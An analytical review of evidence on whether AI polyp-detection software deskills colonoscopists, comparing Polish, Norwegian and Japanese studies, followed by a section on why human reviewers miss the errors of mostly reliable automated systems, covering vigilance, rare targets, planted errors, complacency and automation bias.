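The suspension may have mattered more by changing which patients came in. People who had been waiting for a routine appointment could differ from those the clinics saw in the autumn, when places were scarcer. Clinics usually see the most urgent cases first, but it is hard to say which way this would move the rate. In this study, doctors found adenomas in fewer of the patients with alarm symptoms, such as bleeding or weight loss, than in the others.

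### Regression to the mean

The clinics with the highest initial detection rates had the largest drops. Siddique took this to mean that the best performers are at the greatest risk of deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues mention a less alarming explanation, regression to the mean. A clinic with an unusually high rate over three months has probably had some good luck, so its next rate will tend to be closer to its long-term average even if nothing about the doctors changes.

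Regression to the mean can explain why the rate fell more at Clinic 3 than at Clinic 2. It cannot easily explain why the combined rate for all four clinics fell, because the clinics were included for taking part in ACCEPT rather than for having high rates in the autumn of 2021.

### No blinding and no clinics without AI

The endoscopists always knew whether the software was running, since they could see its marks on the screen. They may have searched less carefully on days without AI, perhaps because they regarded those days as second best. If so, the introduction of AI caused the fall, but the doctors could have been just as capable as before. The researchers extracted the data only after both periods had ended, so the doctors were unlikely to be adjusting their work to suit this comparison.

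The study's most serious weakness is that every clinic in it introduced AI, so Budzyń and colleagues could compare the doctors only with themselves a few months earlier. Anything else that changed in between could have affected the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, changes in the patients and seasonal effects as possible explanations.

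Random assignment in ACCEPT allows a fair comparison between days with and without AI in the later period, but it does not solve this problem, because the same doctors worked on both kinds of day and all of them had been using AI. A better comparison would include similar Polish clinics that had no AI over the same six months, since they would have gone through the same winter and the same suspension of screening. If their rate had stayed near 28 per cent, AI would be the most likely cause of the drop. A fall to 22 per cent in those clinics too would mean that other causes could account for the whole drop.

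### Why the rate was low even with AI

With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had any AI. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.80, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 1.02, so the difference could be due to chance. But randomised trials suggest that the detection rate should have clearly risen. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which the rate was 44.7 per cent with computer-aided detection and 36.7 per cent without, about a fifth higher. A similar gain would have brought the Polish doctors to about 34 per cent.

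The detection rate may have fallen because fewer of the later patients had adenomas, even though the doctors were as skilled as before. In that case, they would now find adenomas in only 22.4 per cent of patients without help, and the software would have raised this to 25.3 per cent, a smaller gain than in the trials but in the same direction.

The other possibility is that the doctors changed, perhaps because they had begun to rely on the green box and searched less thoroughly even when the software was running. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so it cannot make up for a doctor who moves past a fold too quickly. It also misses some growths that a more attentive doctor would have noticed. Doctors like this would do better with AI than without it, but could still do worse than before they first used it.

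Both accounts predict the order that Budzyń and colleagues found, with the highest rate before AI, the lowest without it afterwards, and the AI-assisted rate in between. Both could also be partly true. But the second is a stronger claim, because it requires the harm from relying on AI to outweigh the help from having it switched on, within about three months. A general fall requires no such effect, so it probably explains at least part of the result.

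### Do trials overstate the benefit of AI?

Budzyń and colleagues drew a wider conclusion from the same three rates. Most trials of CADe compare colonoscopies with the software to colonoscopies without it, and treat the second group's care as ordinary care. But if the doctors in a trial use AI for some patients and lose some of their unaided ability as a result, the second group gets worse care than it would have had before the trial, which makes the software look better than it is.

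The Polish figures show how this could happen. A trial run only in the later period would have found detection rates of 25.3 per cent with AI and 22.4 per cent without, a gain of about three points. A clinic that compared its AI-assisted rate with its own earlier rate would have found a loss of about three points. A doctor who already uses AI can use the trial's result to decide whether to switch it on for the next patient, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the software needs the comparison with the earlier rate.

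The argument is a sound warning about how researchers choose control groups, but there is little evidence that doctors' earlier exposure to AI has distorted actual trials. The argument holds only if AI caused the fall in detection in Poland. Zhou added that it is difficult to support without checking, trial by trial, whether the doctors who worked without CADe had already been exposed to it. Researchers could also check whether detection without AI declined during each trial, as it should have if exposure was making the doctors worse.

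Other evidence also gives reason to doubt that the gains in trials carry over to everyday practice. Zhou's own unit at Stanford tried a CADe system for three months and found adenomas in 40.1 per cent of patients with it and 41.8 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, a 2026 study of 17,604 colonoscopies, found detection rates of 29.5 per cent with AI and 27.3 per cent without. The gain came mainly from tiny adenomas, and AI made no significant difference to advanced ones. The American Gastroenterological Association decided in 2025 to make no recommendation for or against CADe because the evidence about its effect on cancer and deaths was so uncertain.

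### The letters and the reply

The journal published several letters about the study in December 2025. In one, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors who use AI may be shifting their effort instead of losing ability. With software to spot polyps, an endoscopist might watch each frame less closely and spend more time bringing hidden parts of the bowel into view. They considered this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails, for example through practice without it.

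If the doctors had used the attention freed by AI to expose more of the bowel, their detection rate with AI should have risen above the earlier 28.4 per cent. It was lower, so there is no sign in these data that patients benefited from the shift in attention, though a change in the mix of patients could have hidden a benefit.

Another letter, from Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, raised sessile serrated lesions, a different kind of precancerous growth that looks unlike ordinary adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues had left these lesions out of the ADR to match the measure used in earlier research on cancer risk. In their reply, they agreed that any deskilling might be greater for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort.

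The researchers were more cautious in the reply than in some of their earlier statements. In the original article they had written that exposure to AI "reduced" the ADR, although in the summary they wrote only that it "might" do so. Two of them had told GI & Hepatology News that the size and consistency of the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". In the reply they called their work "hypothesis-generating" and said that the field needed high-quality studies to determine whether the effect was genuine.

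Some later coverage left out that caution. Lenharo (July 2026) wrote in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that evidence suggests deskilling through AI "is starting to happen" in medicine and other fields, under a headline that called the early results "not good". The Polish study is a good reason to look for deskilling in other hospitals, as researchers in Norway and Japan have since done, but it is too weak to show that AI has already made doctors less skilled.

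Even if AI did cause the fall, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades, as both Hulleman and Osmani pointed out. The doctors had also kept using the skill, since they did 47 per cent of the later colonoscopies in the study without AI. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study, gave NPR a different explanation: "We are subconsciously waiting for the green box to come out". If he is right, the doctors could still recognise an adenoma as well as before but were not looking as hard.

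## Lost skill or changed attention in colonoscopy

If AI caused the fall in detection in Poland, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, it could have done so by eroding doctors' skill or by temporarily changing how they searched. Doctors who could no longer recognise adenomas would miss them even when they tried their best, and would go on missing them after the clinic removed the software, until they relearned the skill. If doctors had only searched less carefully while AI was part of their routine, they should recover soon after it was gone.

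Romańczyk told Science in Poland that the Polish team did not know whether the doctors had seen less without AI or had carried out the examination differently, according to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, a Czech news report. The team also did not establish whether the detection rate recovered, because the change in patients complicated any follow-up.

### Did the doctors lose practice?

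Disuse is a weak explanation because the doctors' unaided diagnostic colonoscopies fell by less than a fifth, from 795 before AI arrived to 648 after. They also lost some practice when Poland suspended screening, but that had nothing to do with the software.

The doctors also kept using most of the skill when the software was on, since they still had to look behind the folds and judge each box. Tatel found that even occasional use slows the loss of accuracy, and these doctors were searching for adenomas several times a week.

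### Where doctors look

A change in attention can affect detection much faster than a change in skill. *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, from the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA), describes a trial in which a device tracked endoscopists' eyes and guided their gaze towards the outer parts of the screen. The 18 endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 53.3 per cent of patients with the guidance and 39.2 per cent without it, although they spent about the same time looking. They could not have become that much more skilled the moment the device came on, so the guidance must have changed where they looked or, because they knew when they had it, how hard they tried. They found about as many advanced adenomas either way, and the fall in detection in Poland was likewise confined to less advanced ones.

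CADe also seems to change how people look at the screen. In a study by Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, 21 endoscopy staff watched 29 short colonoscopy videos, 17 of which contained a polyp. They watched the set twice, three weeks apart, once with the software's boxes and once without. The median distance their eyes travelled was about 7 per cent shorter with the boxes (233 centimetres, compared with 249 without). In the videos without a polyp, where people had to keep searching, it was about 11 per cent shorter. Troya and colleagues suspected that the participants were waiting for a box to appear, much as Romańczyk later said of his colleagues.

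The participants still found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps with the boxes, the same as without them, though a test this easy was unlikely to reveal a small loss. They were no faster with the software, even though it typically marked a polyp within 1.2 seconds and they took about 3 seconds. They mistook normal bowel lining for a polyp in a median of six videos with the software, compared with four without it. They were watching recordings, so they could not steer towards anything that looked suspicious.

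Shorter eye movements don't necessarily mean a worse search. In *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, Ishibashi, Okusa and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of five expert endoscopists during 158 colonoscopies, excluding time spent examining or removing polyps. In the examinations where an adenoma was found, the endoscopists' eyes moved an average of 29.9 pixels between measurements, compared with 33.3 in the others. They also spent more of the time looking at the bottom edge of the screen, 13.7 per cent compared with 9.6. A doctor whose eyes travel less may therefore be searching more carefully or may be staring at the middle of the screen, and we can't tell which from the total distance measured in Troya's experiment.

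People may also search less thoroughly when they expect help later. In US breast screening, readers must examine the X-ray unaided before they look at the computer's marks (Kunar, 2022, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*). Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, imitated this arrangement with 52 non-experts. The participants searched 100 synthetic images for clusters of tiny calcium deposits, which can be a sign of breast cancer. When they knew marks would follow, they covered significantly less of the image in their initial search.

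Hulleman, who questioned the Polish result in the NPR report, was one of the researchers. Their experiment supports the idea that people search differently when they expect help, but it does not show that this is harmful. Participants found more of the targets that the computer marked and did about as well as usual on those it missed.

In colonoscopy, the boxes appear during the search, which may carry a greater risk. In *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere* (2012), Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe gave visual search tasks to 47 untrained observers. In their first experiment, observers without computer marks found 81 per cent of the targets. Those with marks found 97 per cent of the targets the computer had marked but only 56 per cent of those it had missed, according to Health Imaging's *Missing the mark*.

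All these changes occurred while people had the software or expected to have it. On their unaided days, the Polish doctors knew that no box would appear. Attention can explain the fall only if the doctors carried a habit over from the days with AI. This is plausible because people scan a screen largely without thinking. But neither Troya nor Du-Crow tested whether the altered search continued once people no longer expected help.

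### Norwegian doctors after the software had gone

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for effects that last after endoscopists stop using the software. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without CADe, then with it, then without it again. Six had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven had each done between 100 and 1,000.

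The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Norway's quality register uses this measure because it correlates with the adenoma detection rate (ADR) and does not require a laboratory report. The odds ratios compare the last phase with the first, and the brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| | Before CADe | With CADe | After CADe | Odds ratio, after against before |
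|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

Neither group was clearly better or worse after using CADe. For the experienced doctors, the interval corresponds to a final detection rate between about 23 and 31 per cent, which excludes a fall of much more than five percentage points. The Polish odds ratio of 0.69 lies outside this interval, but the Polish study's interval, from 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps it. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide between two such studies about seven times in 100. The Norwegian result therefore counts against a large lasting loss but does not rule out a small one.

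The result for the inexperienced doctors is less certain. The interval for their change runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of almost seven. The apparent rise from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent came mostly from a change in who did the colonoscopies, since the doctors who did the most in the last phase had high rates from the start. Three of the seven doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in that phase. The odds ratio of 1.03 adjusts for differences between doctors but not between patients. The later patients were older, with a median age of 61 instead of 56, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes should have made polyps easier to find, so a comparison that also adjusted for patient differences might have shown a slight decline.

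These doctors were also still learning. On average, their colonoscopies in the last phase took place 17 months after those in the first, so improvement with experience could have hidden some harm from the software. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant effect of time on detection, but they acknowledged that time makes it hard to draw conclusions about skill. Their claim that the results argue against an erosion of skill "at least for nonexperienced endoscopists" is therefore stronger than the data allow. The experienced group is the better test because it was larger in every phase, its patients' median age was the same before and after, and its members had less left to learn.

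Even the experienced group could have lost some skill without the study detecting it. The study's measure counted only growths of at least 5 millimetres, so if the adenomas that Polish doctors found less often were mostly tiny, doctors in Norway could have missed many more of these without affecting the result. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may have mostly ignored it and never come to depend on it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some were reluctant to use it effectively, and report that its sound signal annoyed some endoscopists.

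### Testing on alternate days and testing after removal

The Norwegian and Polish doctors also differed in how long they had been without AI. In Poland, doctors had the software on some days and not on others, so a doctor who had begun to wait for the green box had little time to drop the habit before the next day with AI. In Norway, the experienced doctors' colonoscopies in the last phase took place, on average, about four months after their colonoscopies with CADe. A temporary change in attention could therefore have lowered detection in Poland but disappeared in Norway before the researchers looked for it, whereas a lasting loss of skill should appear in both countries.

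Pedersen and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the different results. It is a reasonable guess, but their study cannot confirm it. The Norwegian doctors did not alternate between days with and without CADe during the middle phase, so nobody knows whether their unaided detection fell and then recovered or stayed the same throughout.

The last phase also gave the doctors time to relearn. The experienced doctors averaged 174 unaided colonoscopies each during it. If they had lost some skill and regained it within the first 20 or 30, the average for the whole phase would barely show it. Counting each doctor's first few weeks without CADe separately would help, though each count would be small. Individual rates varied widely even over whole phases. One experienced doctor's rate fell from 36.1 to 28.5 per cent, while another's rose from 14.3 to 27.7. In all, three experienced doctors had lower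 rates after CADe and three had higher ones.

### Three years at a Japanese centre

A Japanese study came closer to the Polish conditions, because its doctors kept working both with and without CADe. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one centre that had installed the software in half of its endoscopy rooms, from January 2021 to December 2023. The study covered 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The researchers excluded most of the centre's patients, including those with known polyps and those examined by novices, then matched 2,356 colonoscopies with CADe to 2,356 without it in similar patients.

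The researchers tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total that moves up or down after each examination depending on whether the doctor found an adenoma. When the total is plotted, a lasting change in performance changes the slope of the line. The researchers classed doctors as high detectors if they had found adenomas in at least 25 per cent of patients before CADe arrived. High detectors improved over the three years, even in the rooms without CADe. Low detectors showed no significant change in those rooms. Both groups did better with the software on.

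Regression to the mean cannot explain this pattern, because it would have brought the two groups closer together.

CADe may still not have caused the improvement. Over three years, doctors gain experience, and a centre may buy better equipment or give its staff more feedback. Pedersen and colleagues made this objection to the Japanese study, which, like the Polish study, had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. A long trend also reveals a gradual decline better than it reveals a drop in the first few weeks, and the Polish doctors' rate was already lower within about three months.

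An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), presents the study as the first robust evidence that long-term use of CADe does not deskill endoscopists. It also mentions reasons for caution: the study covered a single centre, and the team included developers of the software. But the editorial wrongly states that the Polish decline occurred "especially among less experienced endoscopists". Every doctor in the Polish study had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, as Zhou noted in her summary. Inexperience therefore can't explain why that study found a decline and the Japanese one did not.

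### Did CADe distract doctors from dangerous growths?

Henry and East (2026) drew a more worrying conclusion from the Japanese data in a February letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. They pointed out that doctors without CADe had found significantly more of the larger adenomas, high-grade adenomas (those closest to becoming cancer) and invasive cancers. They suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. They also doubted that a higher ADR means as much when it results from using the software. In their view, the rate predicts cancer risk because it reflects how carefully a doctor inspects the bowel, and a doctor who finds extra tiny adenomas with CADe has not necessarily inspected it more carefully.

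*Reply to Henry and East*, by the Japanese researchers, reports that doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas without CADe and 72 with it, and 31 invasive cancers without it and 16 with it. Per patient, the difference in high-grade adenomas is small enough to be chance. It looks much larger in the reply's percentages, which are 4.6 per cent without CADe and 3.0 per cent with it. These percentages make sense as shares of all the growths that doctors found in each group, since 4.6 per cent of 2,356 patients would be 108, not 79. Doctors with CADe found many more small growths, so the high-grade ones made up a smaller share.

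The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss as chance, because the two groups were the same size. Distraction is still an unlikely cause, because the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres in diameter, and an endoscopist would probably not overlook something that large because of a box around a tiny polyp. The reply more plausibly attributes the difference to patient characteristics that the matching did not capture. More of the patients in the rooms without CADe may have had cancer.

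Even if Henry and East are right, distraction is a problem while the software is on and would not make doctors worse when it is off. In their letter, they treat the Japanese study as a sign that deskilling "may be less of an issue" with continuous exposure.

### Which explanations survive

The literature search in *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on skill after exposure to AI. The Norwegian and Japanese studies belong in the comparison because they also measured detection without AI after doctors had used it. The two laboratory experiments are relevant only to the proposed change in attention.

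| Study | Design | Exposure to software | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced doctors, before and after AI arrived | About three months, with AI on some days only | ADR without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 13 doctors in three successive phases | One phase with AI, then none | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | No clear change after removal |
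| Okumura and colleagues | 53 doctors at one centre, matched patients | Three years, with AI in half the rooms | Trend in ADR without AI | No decline; high detectors improved |
| Troya and colleagues | 21 staff, same videos with and without AI | One viewing with boxes | Eye travel and polyps found | Eyes travelled about 7% less; same number of polyps |
| Du-Crow and colleagues | 52 non-experts, synthetic breast images | Marks after an initial search | Area searched and targets found | Smaller area; no clear loss on unmarked targets |

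A large, lasting loss of skill is the hardest explanation to defend. The Polish doctors had too much practice for such a loss to be likely, the experienced Norwegian doctors showed no sign of it months after they stopped using CADe, and the Japanese doctors' performance did not decline over three years. A smaller loss is still possible, and so is a temporary one that doctors recover from after a few weeks of working unaided.

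A temporary change in attention fits the results from Poland and Norway well. The Japanese results are harder to explain this way, because doctors there also moved back and forth between working with and without CADe, yet their unaided detection held up. Their detection may have dipped early, and growing experience later made up for it. They may also have relied on the software less, or changing rooms may have reminded them to search for themselves. None of the studies tested these possibilities.

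AI may also have had no effect on unaided detection anywhere, and the Polish rate may have fallen because patients and working conditions changed that winter. This explanation fits all three clinical studies without any further assumption about how doctors search. The evidence that AI caused the fall is still weak, but if it did, changed attention is a better explanation than lost skill, because attention can change quickly and there is laboratory evidence that software alters where people look.

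A trial could settle much of this by testing doctors on days without AI during a period when they otherwise use it, testing them again in the first weeks after they stop, and comparing them with doctors who never had it. Researchers could also show both groups recordings with known, hard-to-see polyps before and after the period of AI use. People tend to try hard when they know they are being tested, so a worse score on the recordings would point to lost skill. If the scores held steady while detection in the clinic fell, the doctors would still have the skill but would not be using it fully.

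## Why reviewers miss the errors of systems that are usually right

Reviewers who know a subject thoroughly and have lost none of their skill can still miss a system's errors, either because they don't look closely or because they trust the system over their own judgment. Both mistakes tend to become more likely as the system gets more reliable.

### Long watches

During the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after the first 30 to 45 minutes of a shift. N. H. Mackworth, whose work Bainbridge relied on, studied the problem by having Royal Air Force observers watch a clock for two hours. Its hand normally moved one step at a time, and they had to report when it jumped two. They missed more jumps after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such shifts to 30 minutes. Psychologists call this fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement.

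Watching the clock is more like working in a control room than like reviewing. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a jump is over in an instant, whereas a mammogram (a breast X-ray) stays on the screen until the reader moves on. Readers can also slow down or take a break. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) examined whether readers still get worse during a session, using the records of 360 experts who had read mammograms from 1,069,566 women in England.

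The experts detected cancers at about the same rate throughout sessions of up to 200 women, while the share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.66 to 3.24 per cent and their average reading time fell from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds. They gave fewer false alarms without detectably missing more cancers, though a modest decline in detection is still possible. With every five extra women, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, that compounds to a fall in the odds of about 8 per cent, with an interval from a 21 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise.

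The usual remedy is compulsory breaks, which airport rules require every 20 to 30 minutes. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting breast screening experts choose how long their sessions last. They cite a field study in which baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour found as many simulated threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes. Choosing the session length probably also suits people who review documents at their own pace. It may not suit an endoscopist, because a growth on live video can be visible as briefly as a jump of the hand on Mackworth's clock.

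### Rare errors

The frequency of errors seems to matter more for reviewers than time on the job. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only one picture in a hundred did, they missed 30 per cent and decided much faster that a picture contained no tool, which suggests they gave up searching early.

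Experts are affected too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had specialists read the same mammograms in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and in a set where it was common. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that the specialists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent in the other set. The setting and the frequency of cancer both changed, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

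*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) offers a more hopeful explanation for many misses, which is that people get used to pressing the button for "nothing there" and press it before they can stop themselves. Letting them correct their last answer would fix these slips, but not the misses where they never looked at the target. Those made up more than half of the misses in a later eye-tracking experiment (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026), in which students missed 32 per cent of rare targets.

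The effect of rarity also depends on the task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because its images were fairly easy to read. If so, rarity should cause more misses when errors are harder to see.

### Why a more accurate system is harder to check

These experiments tested how well people find objects in pictures, but a reviewer of AI output is also looking for something that becomes rarer as the system improves. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs and misses errors at the rates Wolfe and colleagues found. If half of the outputs are wrong, the reviewer catches 465 errors and misses 35. If only ten are wrong, the reviewer catches seven and misses three. The reviewer misses fewer errors in the second case, but the share missed rises from 7% to 30%, and the reviewer has to check about 140 outputs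 for each error caught.

Missing some of these errors is reasonable. Suppose a reviewer notices something odd about an output, and such oddities are ten times as common in wrong outputs as in right ones. If a share *e* of all outputs are wrong, the chance that this one is wrong is 10*e* / (10*e* + 1 − *e*). If *e* is 20 per cent, the chance is 71 per cent, so the reviewer should reject the output. If *e* is 1 per cent, the chance is 9 per cent, and a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible will accept it. But with a very accurate system, this rule lets through every error that gives only a faint sign. That makes it a bad rule when missing an error is far worse than taking a second look. Breast screening experts follow a more cautious rule, since they call back several healthy women for every cancer they find.

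The remaining errors may also be less familiar. If developers fix the most frequent kinds first, reviewers are left with many kinds that are each very rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied how well people find rare items, using data from millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. Players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players have less at stake than real screeners, so the exact figures may not apply to paid work.

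### Planted errors

If people miss targets because targets are rare, an employer can add fake ones. Many countries require airports to do this with threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who spots the threat learns at once that it was not real. Managers use the results to monitor screeners and give extra training to those who miss too many.

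Most other attempts to stop people from missing rare targets have failed. Wolfe's group tried seven, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short periods when targets were common and people received feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

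Becker and colleagues got a clearer result by mixing the planted targets in with the ordinary pictures. In their first experiment, students searched 250 pictures, a tenth of which contained a target. Some students also saw 50 extra pictures with planted targets, and after each of these pictures the screen showed where the target was. Those students found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent. In the eye-tracking experiment, planted targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent.

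However, when students had to look for two kinds of target and only one kind was planted, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking may explain this result, since it showed that students with planted targets looked first at items that resembled the targets planted most often, but did not look at more items before giving up.

This is a serious limitation for AI review. A law firm that plants invented citations in AI drafts may make its reviewers better at noticing invented citations, but they could still overlook a clause the AI has misread. Planted errors can also measure how well reviewers find errors, even if they don't improve it. Employers do not normally know how many errors a reviewer has missed, but they know how many they planted. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50 and 70 per cent.

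Planting errors adds work, and the same effort might achieve more elsewhere. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that, in simulated breast screening, inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each case.

Bainbridge noted that people often suggested keeping operators alert by giving them more to detect, but she warned against artificially making the computer fail more often, because operators would then stop trusting it. Airports can plant a fake gun in a suitcase without this problem because the gun is not a fault in the scanner. But an error planted in an AI's draft looks like the AI's own, so reviewers may conclude that the system is worse than it is and start rejecting good work.

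Revealing each planted error right after the reviewer's decision should limit this damage and would keep the error out of the finished work. But the last experiment by Becker and colleagues suggests that planted targets help by making people think targets are more common, not through the feedback alone. The method may therefore depend on reviewers overestimating the error rate, so an employer would have to watch for needless rejections as well as misses.

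### Complacency and feedback

People also check less when a system behaves predictably and they have other things to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants spent four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with malfunctions. For some participants, the automation detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

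After about 20 minutes, participants who had other tasks to do were much worse at noticing the malfunctions the automation missed if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed such failures very well in both cases. An office worker with a long queue of approvals and an assistant of steady quality is in a similar position to the participants with several tasks. An employer can shorten the queue, but would not make the assistant erratic to keep the worker alert.

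Feedback is another possible remedy. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants saw the right answer after every question they discussed with a language model, and soon learned to rely on the model according to its accuracy. Such prompt, clear feedback is unusual. People who follow financial or career advice from a language model may not find out for years whether it was good.

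Doctors can struggle to notice an AI's errors even when feedback arrives quickly. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as either very or barely sensitive to a medicine. Both groups of patients responded equally well, but the physicians had trouble learning this. In the first experiment the medicine worked only moderately well for everyone, so no single patient's response could prove the classification wrong. Reviewers probably learn best from feedback that clearly shows whether a particular output was correct.

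### When doctors receive wrong advice

A reviewer who looks carefully may still defer to the system. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of this automation bias. The researchers had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

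| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. But the gaps in accuracy between readings with correct and wrong suggestions overstate the harm done by the wrong ones, because the correct ones probably helped. There are no figures here for readings without any suggestion. Hospitals would also be unlikely to buy a product that was wrong in 30 per cent of cases, though they might place more trust in a more accurate one.

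More recent trials have used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In it, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

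The doctors with flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent. Half of the recommendations in the flawed set were sound, so these averages probably understate the effect of the wrong ones. If the sound ones did no harm, the loss on the other three cases was about 28 points. About 70 per cent of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice may have been greater. Both groups had access to AI, so the trial does not show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

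A case that misleads the AI may mislead the doctor too, so agreement with a wrong answer is not always due to automation bias. Bad advice can also mislead doctors when it comes from a person. Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by people but labelled some of it as AI output. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts that inaccurate advice lowered accuracy whichever label it carried.

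A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reports that experts and people with more self-confidence were less likely to follow incorrect advice from AI. But experts may also reject good advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear conditions from images and then saw the AI's recommendation. When the two differed, professors accepted the recommendation 65.8 per cent of the time, senior residents 84.0 per cent and junior residents 79.7 per cent. The professors' final diagnosis was correct in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected the recommendation.

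### Judging before seeing the answer

Designers can require reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such steps and found that people relied less on wrong advice with these steps than when the AI only explained its advice. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so busy reviewers may resist them.

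Recording their own answer before seeing the AI's can make people less likely to agree with the AI without making them better at telling when it is wrong. In an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders with 70 US doctors in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Doctors who judged first scored 82 per cent and those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did better than doctors using only conventional resources, who scored 75 per cent. But on final diagnoses and next steps, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who judged first. The AI scored 87 per cent on its own and the researchers had not planted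 errors, so following it usually helped. The trial is therefore better evidence of how much accuracy doctors lose by judging first than of how well judging first protects them against bad advice.

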